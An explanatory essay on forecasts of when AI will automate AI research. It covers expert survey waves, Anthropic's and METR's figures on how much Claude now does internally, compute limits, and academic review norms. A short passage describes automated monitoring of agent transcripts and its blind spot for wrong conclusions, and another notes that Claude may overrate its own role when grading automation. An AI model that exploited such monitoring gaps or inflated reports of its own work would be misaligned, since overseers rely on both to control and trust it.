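Researchers have run the survey several times with nearly identical questions. The 2016 wave went to authors from two conferences and received 352 responses, according to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019). Grace and colleagues compare it with the 2022 and 2023 waves.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
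| Every task, 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| Every task, 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Every occupation, 10% chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| Every occupation, 50% chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Gap between the 50% dates | 77 years | 104 years | 69 years |

The forecast date for AI doing every task barely moved for six years, then came forward by 13 years in about fourteen months, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. The 2023 survey covered more conferences, but this made little difference, because authors from the original two conferences gave much the same answers as everyone else. That period of rapid progress therefore moved the date by less than the choice between asking about fixed years and asking about fixed probabilities did.

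The dates for particular tasks were much steadier. Of the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 waves, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later, and the average shift was one year. The date for "AI researcher", however, moved by about 22 years in the fixed-probabilities format. Researchers had evidently changed their minds about the distant future without changing them much about the tasks in between. Of the 18 tasks that were also in the first wave, in 2016, 15 had later dates in the newer waves, even though the date by which machines could do every task had moved earlier.

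The date for automating every occupation moved 26 years later and then 48 years earlier. Only 97 people answered that question in 2016 and 202 in 2022, so some of this movement is probably noise. Even so, a date that moves by decades between surveys is weak evidence of what researchers believe.

Following the same people over time doesn't avoid the problem. For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed some of the 2016 respondents again in 2019. Forecasts for high-level machine intelligence had changed by a statistically significant amount among the 22 people who were given fixed years and asked for probabilities, but not among the 27 who were given probabilities and asked for years. Both groups were tiny, but they would have led to different conclusions about whether opinion had shifted.

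AI Impacts ran another wave in 2024, after a further year of progress. In October 2025, Grace wrote that its results were coming soon.

### Does wording explain the gap between labs and academics?

The gap between the survey and the labs depends on which question a writer quotes. Compared with a lab date of 2028, the survey's date is 19 years later for the task question and 88 years later for the occupation question. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the survey and found seven that reported either date. Six gave only the date for tasks, and one gave both.

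Definitions can move dates by decades, which is enough to produce a gap as large as the one between labs and academics, but that doesn't show they caused it. The survey measured the effect of randomly assigning different questions to people from one population. Wording could explain the gap between two populations only if lab staff were also answering an easier question than academics, or reading the same question as an easier one. The survey has no evidence on either point, because it didn't ask what respondents had in mind or separate frontier labs from the rest of industry.

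The survey team checked whether several characteristics, including working in industry or academia, were related to people's forecasts. Most had no statistically significant link. The exceptions they describe are gender, which was related to how good or bad people expected the outcome to be, and region. People who took their first degree in Asia expected machines to do every task 11 years sooner than the rest. This hints that working in industry rather than academia doesn't make a big difference to the date people give, though a difference confined to a few frontier labs could easily disappear among all the other companies.

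Wording doesn't easily explain the lab leaders' early dates either, because their forecasts aren't limited to narrow tasks. Altman's target for 2028 is a "legitimate AI researcher", which sounds like an occupation, although OpenAI's definition keeps people in charge. Clark's forecast is for AI R&D with no human involvement, which is about as broad as a definition of automated research can get. He also gave a probability for a fixed year, the format that produced later dates among the conference authors. He chose the year himself, so the effect may not carry over, but if it did, asking him for the year with a 50% chance would produce an earlier date and widen the gap.

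Lab staff may also be less sensitive to wording. Only 7.6% of the survey's respondents had given "a great deal" of thought to when high-level machine intelligence might arrive, and people who have never settled on a date have to make one up from whatever the question suggests. Someone who plans research around AI progress every day may have a firmer view and give the same date however the question is worded, or may just be more used to thinking in terms of tasks.

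An experiment could separate these possibilities by randomly assigning the two wordings among lab researchers and among academics. Suppose academics said 2040 for the tasks of AI research and 2080 for the job, while lab researchers said 2029 and 2031. The wording would then move the academics' date by 40 years and the lab researchers' by 2, and the two groups would still be 11 years apart on the task question.

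## What do frontier-lab researchers do, and how much of it do AI agents do now?

AI agents now write most of the code at Anthropic, run many of its experiments and track down some of the failures. People still choose most research directions and decide which results to trust. This division of work could help explain why the labs give early dates for automating AI research. A researcher who spent most of 2024 coding has seen agents take over much of the job, while someone who thinks of research mainly as choosing good questions has seen much less change.

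### The work in 2024

A project at a frontier lab involves choosing a direction, designing experiments, writing code, running and monitoring jobs, diagnosing failures and interpreting results. Moonshot's work on Muon included all of these, from deciding that the optimizer was worth scaling up to working out why it performed worse on bigger models.

Owen (2024), in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, asked eight researchers from companies, nonprofits and universities about their work. They described a loop of hypotheses, experiments and results. Six stressed the importance of planning and hypotheses, but their accounts suggest that these took little time compared with coding and debugging. Senior researchers did more planning and management, but engineering was still a core part of their jobs.

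So AI could take over most of a researcher's hours without contributing any good ideas. The participants disagreed about how many hours, though, perhaps because their jobs differ. Owen described a test in which an agent has to change an existing model to use sparse attention (a version of attention that needs less compute because each token draws on only some of the others), then retrain and evaluate it. One participant thought an agent that could do this would automate 60% of their time. Another said it would save "hours or days in a multi-month project".

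Two of the eight participants expected that within five years agents would carry out experiments from a description in plain English, which could cover half or more of the researchers' work. Four expected assistants that would be useful but could fully automate few tasks, and two expected only a modest effect on research. One participant called a productivity gain of 20–50% an extremely optimistic upper bound, but within two years a lab was reporting much bigger changes.

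### Writing the code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, gives figures on what the company's staff do with Claude, its AI model.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code that Claude wrote | Low single digits (before February 2025) | Over 80% (May 2026) |
| Code merged per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | 1 | 8 times as much (April–June 2026) |
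| Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks | 26% (late 2025) | 76% (May 2026) |
| Claude's average speedup in a test on training code | About 3 times (May 2025) | About 52 times (April 2026) |
| How often Claude's next step beat the researcher's, at 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour | 51% (November 2025) | 64% (April 2026) |

The 80% figure covers only merged code, which engineers have added to the company's main codebase, so it leaves out many scripts and one-off experiments. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more when those are included.

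Anthropic calls the eightfold rise "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Some of the extra code also does jobs that nobody would have bothered with before. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic had long put off this sort of cleanup, so the fixes were presumably worth less to it than four years of an engineer's usual work.

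Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to convert the eightfold rise in code into research output. He assumed that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025. Every economic model he tried then implied that coding agents had more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done. Others at METR disagree with him. The estimate depends heavily on his assumption about the code. If agents take twice as many lines to do the same job, for example, the real increase in code is half as large.

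Other engineers also have to be able to build on Claude's code. Anthropic's staff don't fully agree, but many thought it was worse than their colleagues' code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. An automated reviewer now reads each proposed change. Anthropic tried it on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Human review has still become a bottleneck because Claude produces so much code.

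These figures are hard to compare with other companies'. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) mentions two claims from 2024. OpenAI employees said that the company's o1 model had written changes to its codebase, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated more than a quarter of Google's new code. Claude was then writing only a few per cent of Anthropic's code. Google probably wasn't that far ahead, so the companies may well have counted different things. Google might have included autocomplete suggestions that a programmer accepted, for example. Pichai's figure also covered all of Google, and DeepMind's researchers may use AI quite differently from Gmail's engineers.

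### Experiments with a quick score

Agents do especially well when they can try something, get a score within minutes and try again. In Anthropic's test on training code, Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and repeats. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. Claude Mythos Preview, the version from April 2026, made it 52 times as fast on average.

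A quick, reliable score helps because the agent finds out at once whether a change worked. It can drop a bad idea after a few minutes instead of building the next ten steps on it. It can also make many attempts. If a run takes two minutes, the agent can do 240 in eight hours. Small gains multiply, so fifty changes that each make the code 8% faster would together make it about 47 times as fast. Labs can also train models on tasks like this, since a program can score the attempts. These advantages mostly disappear if a run takes a month, or if nobody knows which number should go up.

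The speedup depends heavily on how slow the starting code was, and Anthropic warns against reading the figure of 52 as a speedup for real training runs. Engineers have presumably already removed most of the inefficiencies that are easy to fix from those runs. The comparison between models is more informative because they all started from the same code.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to work on a similar problem with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active work to speed up a script for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours, or about 1.8 times as fast. The pilot didn't compare AI with no AI, but it suggests that on this kind of task a better model saves a lot of time even for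 people who already have a capable one.

One researcher Owen interviewed in 2024 said it would be harder to automate work such as figuring out how to raise a model's score on a test from 75% to 80%. This now looks close to what agents do best, at least if each attempt takes little time and compute. The agent has to find a method itself, but it can always use the score to check whether it is getting closer. Agents can even design the experiments under these conditions, as they did in an Anthropic safety project where people chose the problem and the scoring.

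OpenAI's results are more mixed. In the company's November figures, agents did well at checking on training runs but failed most of the complex inference coding tasks. Inference code usually has measurable goals too, such as speed, so a measurable goal evidently isn't enough for agents to succeed at complicated tasks.

### Failures and surprising results

Obvious failures tend to be easier to diagnose. In one case Anthropic describes, a routine upgrade started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text about the problem and access to the computers. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging option responsible, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two or three days. But a crash is unmistakable, so Claude could tell after each change whether it had helped.

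Many research failures give no such signal. One of Owen's participants said that code sometimes runs without error but produces mathematically wrong results, which is much harder to debug. Another imagined asking an agent to test a method from a paper and being told that the method had failed. The researcher would then have to decide whether the method was bad or the agent had made a mistake.

This could easily have happened with Muon. An agent that tested it on bigger models without weight decay would have correctly reported that Muon's advantage was shrinking, and a lab that took the report at face value might have dropped the method. Someone had to suspect that Muon was incomplete rather than worse than it had looked.

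Anthropic's 76% success rate is for problems like these, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like. Another copy of Claude grades each session and counts it as a success if the agent clearly did what the user asked without needing correction. This is a reasonable test of whether the user had to step in, but a wrong conclusion could easily pass if the user didn't notice it either. The mix of problems that engineers bring to Claude also changes from month to month, so short-term changes in the rate are less reliable.

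### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has tested one small part of research taste, choosing what to do next in an investigation. From sessions between January and March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on questions such as why a training run kept crashing, it picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction and later corrected it. Anthropic gave various versions of Claude the work up to that point and had them propose a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's choice was better.

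The best model from November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64%. These percentages overstate how well the models do against researchers in general, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher could have done better. When it ran the same test on 127 other moments, where the researcher's choice was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time.

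The two results can be combined in a rough calculation. Suppose a model wins 64% of the time when the researcher has chosen badly and 20% of the time when the researcher has chosen well. If a fraction $p$ of the researcher's choices are bad, the model's overall win rate is

$$0.64\,p + 0.20\,(1 - p)$$

This is more than 50% only if $p$ is above 0.68, so the model would be the better guide only for researchers who go wrong about two-thirds of the time. Real decisions don't divide neatly into good and bad, but the calculation shows why a score of 64% doesn't mean that Claude has better taste than Anthropic's staff. The improvement from 51% to 64% in five months, on the same set of moments, is better evidence that taste can improve as models do.

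Choosing a next step is also a small decision compared with choosing a research direction. A lab that decides to spend a year on optimizers instead of better data may not find out for months whether that was a mistake. Anthropic says that people are still better at choosing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach, although it argues that most progress is incremental and needs little of this judgment. One of its employees said that "humans have ideas" and the models now implement, test and evaluate them about ten times faster than before.

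### Keeping track of the agents

Anthropic introduced a broader measure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026). A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), gives the details. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from internal records in July and sorted them into 542 categories of varying breadth. Claude investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated each kind was on Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5.

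By August, Claude "led" about 26% of the work Anthropic measured, up from under 1% in February. Leading meant doing most of a task from a high-level request while people only supervised. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but none of the work was fully autonomous. Claude both gathered the evidence and gave the ratings, so the figures could be too high if it tends to overrate its own role.

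*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Benjamin Todd, who extends this trend to project that Claude will lead research at Anthropic by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. For this to happen, AI would have to take over the rest of the work about as easily as it took over the first quarter of it. That seems optimistic if the remaining work includes most of the judgement calls.

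Supervising agents is taking up more of people's time. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August interactive agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Staff have built tools to keep track of the agents in response. Anthropic has also been hiring a smaller share of junior technical staff, and its managers now look more for autonomy and judgement than for technical knowledge.

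People can't check everything the agents do, so Anthropic's monitoring is largely automatic. IT之家 reports that one system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look and passes roughly the 50 most urgent to people. That may be enough to catch an agent doing something dangerous, but it would do little to reveal that an agent had drawn the wrong conclusion from an experiment.

### How much faster Anthropic improves its models

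Because of Amdahl's law, agents could do a large share of the tasks and still have little effect on how fast a lab's models improve. METR tried to measure the overall effect in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Bot Mutiny, a website that covers AI, summarised the findings in *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR placed the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, where they interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

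METR's main public evidence is an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. METR compared how fast Anthropic's models rose on the index from March 2024 to October 2025 with how fast they rose after that.

| Basis for the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
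| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise it |

The result for all developers is much lower, which is awkward. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies. It also notes that the models are nearing the maximum score on many of Anthropic's benchmarks. The index covers well-specified tasks, so even a reliable estimate of 1.9 wouldn't show that the models were improving at the same rate on messy real-world work.

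METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Taken literally, this means Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's contribution. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration, but thought that factors other than AI had probably helped to start it in late 2025.

METR also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life". So Anthropic seems to have roughly doubled its pace mainly by delegating work to AI while people stayed in charge of the most important parts. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year.

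Outsiders can't check the most important steps in this argument, so they have to trust METR's judgement, particularly on the 80%. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could speed up other AI developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

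There are some reasons to trust METR. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models. METR also disclosed awkward facts, such as that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. But it depends on the labs for future access, and it acknowledged that criticising the redactions could put that access at risk.

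The public and private versions of Anthropic's assessment also differed. In August 2026, the company told the public that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

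An academic who followed the public releases closely could have missed all of this. Mowshowitz points out that the scores of released models alone could suggest one jump with Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. The acceleration is much clearer when the data include unreleased models. This difference in evidence may explain some of the difference in forecasts between labs and universities, even if both groups mean the same thing by "AI research".

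### The limit set by experiments

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why a lab that improves its models twice as fast needs its researchers to speed up by much more than that. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment. Models get better partly because labs train them with more compute and partly because researchers find better methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If compute still contributes one, methods have to contribute three for the total to double from two to four.

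Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. In a simple version of Cotra's model, progress in methods is

$$P \propto \sqrt{L \times C}$$

where $L$ is research labour, including the AI's, and $C$ is compute for experiments. To triple $P$ with the same $C$, a lab needs nine times as much labour. Cotra allows for some uncertainty and gets a range of four to nine times. She then raises her guess to about ten, because each new improvement is harder to find than the last.

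Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that $C$ probably didn't stay the same. If AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. Tripling both labour and compute would triple $P$, so researchers would need to be three times as productive, not nine times. Tadepalli uses a model that gives labour slightly more weight, with $P \propto L^{0.55}C^{0.45}$. Tripling labour alone would then make progress in methods only about 1.8 times as fast, which is less than half of the increase to triple speed. He concludes that AI accounts for less than 50% of Anthropic's acceleration, compared with METR's figure of 80%.

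His argument depends on how much compute Anthropic moved into experiments, and he infers an increase because Anthropic had an incentive to make one. Some of the gains from that compute might also be due to AI, since the extra chips would have been less useful without agents to write the experiments. Still, both calculations imply that a lab must run more experiments to get the full benefit of faster researchers.

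In March 2024, Forethought asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine that their employer had 30 AI copies of each person, each thinking 30 times as fast. Most said the time needed to run experiments would still be the main constraint. They thought this 900-fold increase in labour might make overall progress between 2 and 20 times as fast. Cotra's square-root rule gives roughly 15 times if compute and methods start out equally important, which is towards the top of their range. Forethought found the five through its own contacts and thinks their views best represent people who expect fairly rapid progress, so more sceptical researchers might give lower numbers.

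One of the five said there was already a backlog of experiments waiting for compute. Several noted that in small experiments, by contrast, coding takes most of the time. Agents should therefore speed up small experiments the most, although the results don't always hold for bigger models. Nearly all academic experiments are small by a lab's standards, so academics might gain at least as much from coding agents, but a run that counts as small at Anthropic could use up a university group's whole monthly budget.

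## What do academic machine-learning researchers count as research?

Academic machine-learning researchers build their careers mainly on papers, so in practice they count work as research if reviewers will accept it as a contribution to the field's knowledge. A better model can support a paper, but most papers don't need one. At a frontier lab, a better model may be very valuable even if nobody can explain why it is better.

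### What conferences ask reviewers to reward

Much of the field publishes at three conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, whose reviewer instructions for 2026 are similar. NeurIPS asks reviewers to judge quality, clarity, significance and originality. ICML uses much the same criteria but calls quality "soundness" and clarity "presentation". ICLR asks reviewers whether a submission will "bring sufficient value to the community and contribute new knowledge".

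Soundness means that the methods are appropriate and the evidence supports the claims. ICML tells reviewers to judge it separately from impact, so a correct paper with a modest contribution can get full marks for soundness. Significance depends mostly on whether others will use the work or build on it. Even a "weak accept" at ICML requires an advance in at least one area of AI that others are likely to build on.

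NeurIPS and ICML both tell reviewers that a paper can be original without introducing an entirely new method, and that new insights into existing methods are just as valuable. ICLR adds that papers don't need state-of-the-art results, meaning the best scores so far on a benchmark. A paper explaining why an optimizer came second could be accepted, even though a lab choosing an optimizer would have little use for the second-best one.

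Engineering counts if other people can learn from it. NeurIPS accepts improved efficiency as an original contribution, and the ICLR 2027 call for papers lists infrastructure, software libraries and hardware among its topics. Moonshot's multi-chip version of Muon could qualify, because other teams could copy the design. Finding the debugging option that was crashing Anthropic's training jobs probably wouldn't qualify, although it saved days of work.

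NeurIPS has a separate category for negative results, with a high standard for significance and originality. The result has to contradict a widely held belief, and the paper has to offer deeper analysis than a report that an experiment failed. The Stanford optimizer study might well have met this standard, since it undercut speedups that many inventors had claimed. Most failed experiments at a lab wouldn't meet it, even if they stop the lab from wasting compute on a bad method.

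Replications get the least credit, and the main criteria at the three conferences don't mention them. The journal TMLR (Transactions on Machine Learning Research) has a special certificate for papers that reproduce earlier work, but these papers must also add a good deal, such as new baselines or further analysis. Simply confirming that a published result holds therefore brings an academic very little credit, though a lab might want exactly that confirmation before spending millions of dollars on a training run.

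### Do reviewers overvalue novelty?

Reviewers may not follow these instructions. Organisers keep reminding them not to insist on new methods or record scores, which suggests that many do.

Some evidence comes from an experiment in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), which collected 298 reviews of project proposals in natural-language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. The reviewers' overall scores had a correlation of 0.73 with their novelty scores and 0.85 with their excitement scores, where 1 would mean that the two always rise and fall together. The correlation with feasibility was only 0.10, so a proposal's overall score had little to do with how feasible reviewers thought it was.

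However, these reviewers were reading plans, so they couldn't know whether a method would work. They may have relied on novelty because it was one of the few things they could judge. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), the same team had researchers carry out some of the ideas and collected new reviews. Almost all the new reviewers considered how well the method had performed, and the overall score was closely related to every other score, so novelty seems to matter most when reviewers have little else to judge.

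The badly tuned AdamW baselines show what can go wrong when researchers chase novelty, since inventors of new optimizers had little incentive to tune AdamW well. Wen and colleagues' careful comparison of ten existing optimizers probably taught the field more than an eleventh optimizer would have.

There is also a case for favouring novelty. Reviewers are volunteers with limited time, and ICLR's organisers want them to spend it on work that is likely to have an impact. A paper that repeats a known result takes about as long to review as a novel one and usually teaches less. In their 2027 call, the organisers ask experienced authors for "slow science" instead of the kind of project those authors would have submitted five years ago and can perhaps now finish in half the time. If AI makes routine papers easier to produce, novelty may become more valuable to reviewers.

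Reviewers also often disagree about which work is good. Si and colleagues split each proposal's reviewers into two groups and checked whether the groups agreed on which proposals were in the top or bottom quarter. The groups agreed 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Agreement on the same check was 72% for papers submitted to ICLR in 2024, where reviewers had results to read.

Conference acceptance is a much worse score for an AI agent to work towards than the running time of training code, because the decision takes months and might have been different with other reviewers. For example, researchers who submitted papers to ICLR on 25 September 2026 will get their decisions on 16 December.

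### How much academic work aims at better frontier models?

The ICLR call lists 19 topics. Some, such as optimization and reinforcement learning, are close to what frontier labs do. The list also includes learning theory, causal reasoning, the effects of AI on society, and applications to robotics, neuroscience and physics. A team could build a model that predicts how a protein folds, or prove that an old algorithm always reaches a solution, without making Claude or GPT any better.

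NeurIPS has separate rules for several of these types of work. Theory papers need correct proofs but no experiments. "Use-inspired" papers must start from a need that people outside the conference already have, and reviewers should expect unusual datasets. There is also a separate track for evaluations and datasets, where the contribution may be a better way to measure models that someone else built. For competitions, NeurIPS asks for scientific insight and lasting resources, "not just a leaderboard".

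Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) come closer than a list of topics to showing how many people do each kind of research. For *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, they collected 11,683 papers from the three conferences and the science journal *Nature Communications*. They used a language model to sort each paper by the gap it addressed and by its type of contribution, with seven categories for each. The types of contribution included deriving a result mathematically, measuring how something behaves, building a tool or dataset, and improving a method's performance.

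They measured how evenly the papers were spread with normalised entropy. If $p_c$ is the share of papers in category $c$, then

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log_2 7}\sum_{c} p_c \log_2 p_c$$

The score is 1 if all seven categories are equally common and 0 if every paper is in the same one. The papers scored about 0.92 for both gaps and contributions, so no single kind of work dominates, although the natural-science papers may account for some of the variety. The categories describe the form of the work rather than its purpose, so a paper that explains why models fail could help a lab as much as one that proposes a new method.

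Plenty of published research is clearly useful to labs. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collected 5,188 papers on machine-learning systems and 3,375 on code generation from the first eight months of 2026, though some of their authors presumably work in industry. Nobody seems to have counted what share of academic papers is meant to improve frontier models, but it is certainly well below 100%. An AI system could therefore build its own successor without being able to do much of what academics call machine-learning research, such as finding out what hospitals need from a model.

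### How does scarce compute affect the choice of problem?

Few university groups could train a frontier model. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs (the chips that train models) at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. That year, companies produced nearly 90% of notable AI models, and Epoch AI found none from academia.

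A rough calculation shows how far four GPUs go. Training takes about six arithmetic operations for each parameter used and each token, so Kimi K2's run took about

$$6 \times (32 \times 10^{9}) \times (15.5 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3 \times 10^{24}$$

operations. Four H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed do about $1.6 \times 10^{15}$ operations a second. They would need roughly 60 years.

*Resource Democratization*, an earlier survey of more than 500 AI researchers published in 2024, reports that they were more concerned about shortages of talent and data than about compute. The survey team told AIhub that compute was less often the reason researchers had to change their plans. CSET, the Georgetown centre that later held the workshop on automating AI R&D, found that academics spent less on compute than people in industry but reported using similar amounts of hardware. Academics said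 more often than people in industry did that their need for compute was growing faster than their access to it.

The survey may be out of date. According to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, the compute used to train notable models has been doubling about every five months, a 28-fold increase in two years. *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (2025) also reports that demand, much of it from AI, increasingly exceeds what traditional campus systems can supply.

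Both surveys could also be right if academics choose projects that suit their hardware. A doctoral student with four GPUs is unlikely to plan a trillion-parameter training run. The student will probably study small models, theory, or how to use models that somebody else has trained, and can then truthfully say that the main difficulty is finding good data or collaborators. Si and colleagues similarly limited their experiment to ideas for prompting (ways of instructing an existing model), partly because testing such ideas takes very little hardware.

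Scarcity doesn't always make academic work less useful or influential. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* points out that academics have often responded to it with creative ideas that others later scaled up. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) examines papers from leading language-processing conferences and casts doubt on whether more GPUs reliably bring more influence. It also cites a 2025 study by Hao and colleagues that found a link between GPUs and both publication and citations in research on large general-purpose models. That link might exist partly because groups with more money also attract stronger students.

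### Can language models come up with good research ideas?

Academics who think of research mainly as having ideas will want to know whether AI can produce good ones. In a 2024 experiment, Si and colleagues paid 49 researchers, mostly doctoral students, $300 each to write one proposal within ten days, with a $1,000 bonus for the best five. They compared the proposals with those from an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each topic, the system looked up related papers and generated 4,000 ideas, only about 200 of them distinct. It then picked the best by comparing them in pairs.

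A language model rewrote all the proposals in the same style, and 79 researchers scored them from 1 to 10 without knowing where they came from. The AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84, a statistically significant difference. The AI ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility, 6.34 against 6.61, but that difference could easily be chance. The human writers may not have offered their best work, since 37 of them thought of their idea on the spot. On average, the writers ranked their submitted ideas in about the top 43% of their past ideas.

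For the follow-up, Si and colleagues recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one an idea on a topic they had chosen. Nineteen got an idea from a person and 24 got one from the AI. The researchers had three months to write the code, run the experiments and write a four-page paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the core method. Another 58 researchers then reviewed the projects without knowing whose idea each one was.

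| Average score from 1 to 10 | Human ideas, before and after | AI ideas, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 → 4.9 | 5.8 → 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 → 4.5 | 5.7 → 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 → 4.8 | 6.0 → 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 → 4.0 | 5.4 → 3.4 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on every measure. The AI ideas also ended up with lower scores on every measure, but with only 43 projects this final difference could be chance.

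Before anyone had run the experiments, reviewers often assumed a method would work and scored it accordingly. They also gave the AI credit for ambitious plans. One of its ideas was to have native speakers of several languages rate a model's answers, and a reviewer thought this could be a major contribution. The person who carried it out used an AI judge instead, and a reviewer then criticised the project for having no human ratings. Researchers replaced human ratings this way in six of the AI projects, but Si and colleagues got the same overall result when they excluded those six.

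The way the AI system chose its ideas may explain more of the drop. It picked a few proposals out of hundreds because they looked good on paper, and some probably looked better than they were. Each human writer submitted only one proposal. A lab that asked a model for hundreds of ideas and tested only the ones that sounded most impressive would have the same problem.

It would be better to test many ideas, as Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) did in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*. Their system proposes ideas, writes the code, runs the experiments and uses the results to propose more ideas. They ran it for ten rounds on two problems with clear scores, using Claude 4.5 models and GPT-5.

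| Problem | Starting point | AI search | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune a small model to solve maths problems | 48.0% correct | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Train a 124-million-parameter model to a target error | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

On the maths problem, the system narrowly beat the best student in a Stanford graduate class. On the training problem, which comes from a public speed contest that Jordan started, the best human entry was more than nine times as fast as the system's. Entrants had been improving on each other's work since 2024, so the contest isn't a fair test of one researcher against one AI system. The team also tried training a model to have better ideas by rewarding it for good results. This improved its average idea but not its best ones, because the model settled on a few simple ideas that were easy to carry out.

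Chen and colleagues also found that narrowness was the main problem. They gave nine models the titles and summaries of four to eight papers that had probably inspired a real paper, and asked for a new idea. Between 47% and 64% of the models' ideas started from a need to connect separate lines of work, compared with 12% of the human ideas. Individual ideas could still be good. The language model that scored them rated Claude Sonnet 4.6 slightly above the human papers at identifying a precise obstacle. But a field that took all its ideas from one of these models would combine existing methods much more often and explain or measure things less often.

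In November 2026, Zhong and colleagues published a test of whether models would choose the same research as people. They gave AI agents the literature up to the end of 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals, and compared them with papers from 2026. Because even human papers on the same subject rarely share an idea, the team used the overlap among those papers as the standard. The overlap between AI proposals and human papers was only 18% as high. The proposals matched the problems people worked on much more often than the solutions. For example, some large models lose time loading parts of themselves into memory. In one human paper, researchers retrained the model to reuse parts it had already loaded. One AI proposal was to leave the model unchanged and try to predict which parts it would need, while another proposal, generated by the same AI, was much the same as the human retraining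 idea.

Of the six models, Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas but got by far the lowest ratings from reviewers, so matching what people did isn't the same as having good taste. The team's blind review, in which 11 reviewers scored 96 AI proposals and 96 human papers, is therefore more useful evidence. On a scale of 0 to 100, the AI proposals averaged 39 overall and the papers 49. The gap was 4 points for presentation and 20 for expected success. One model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored higher than the human papers on soundness, presentation and contribution, but lower on expected success.

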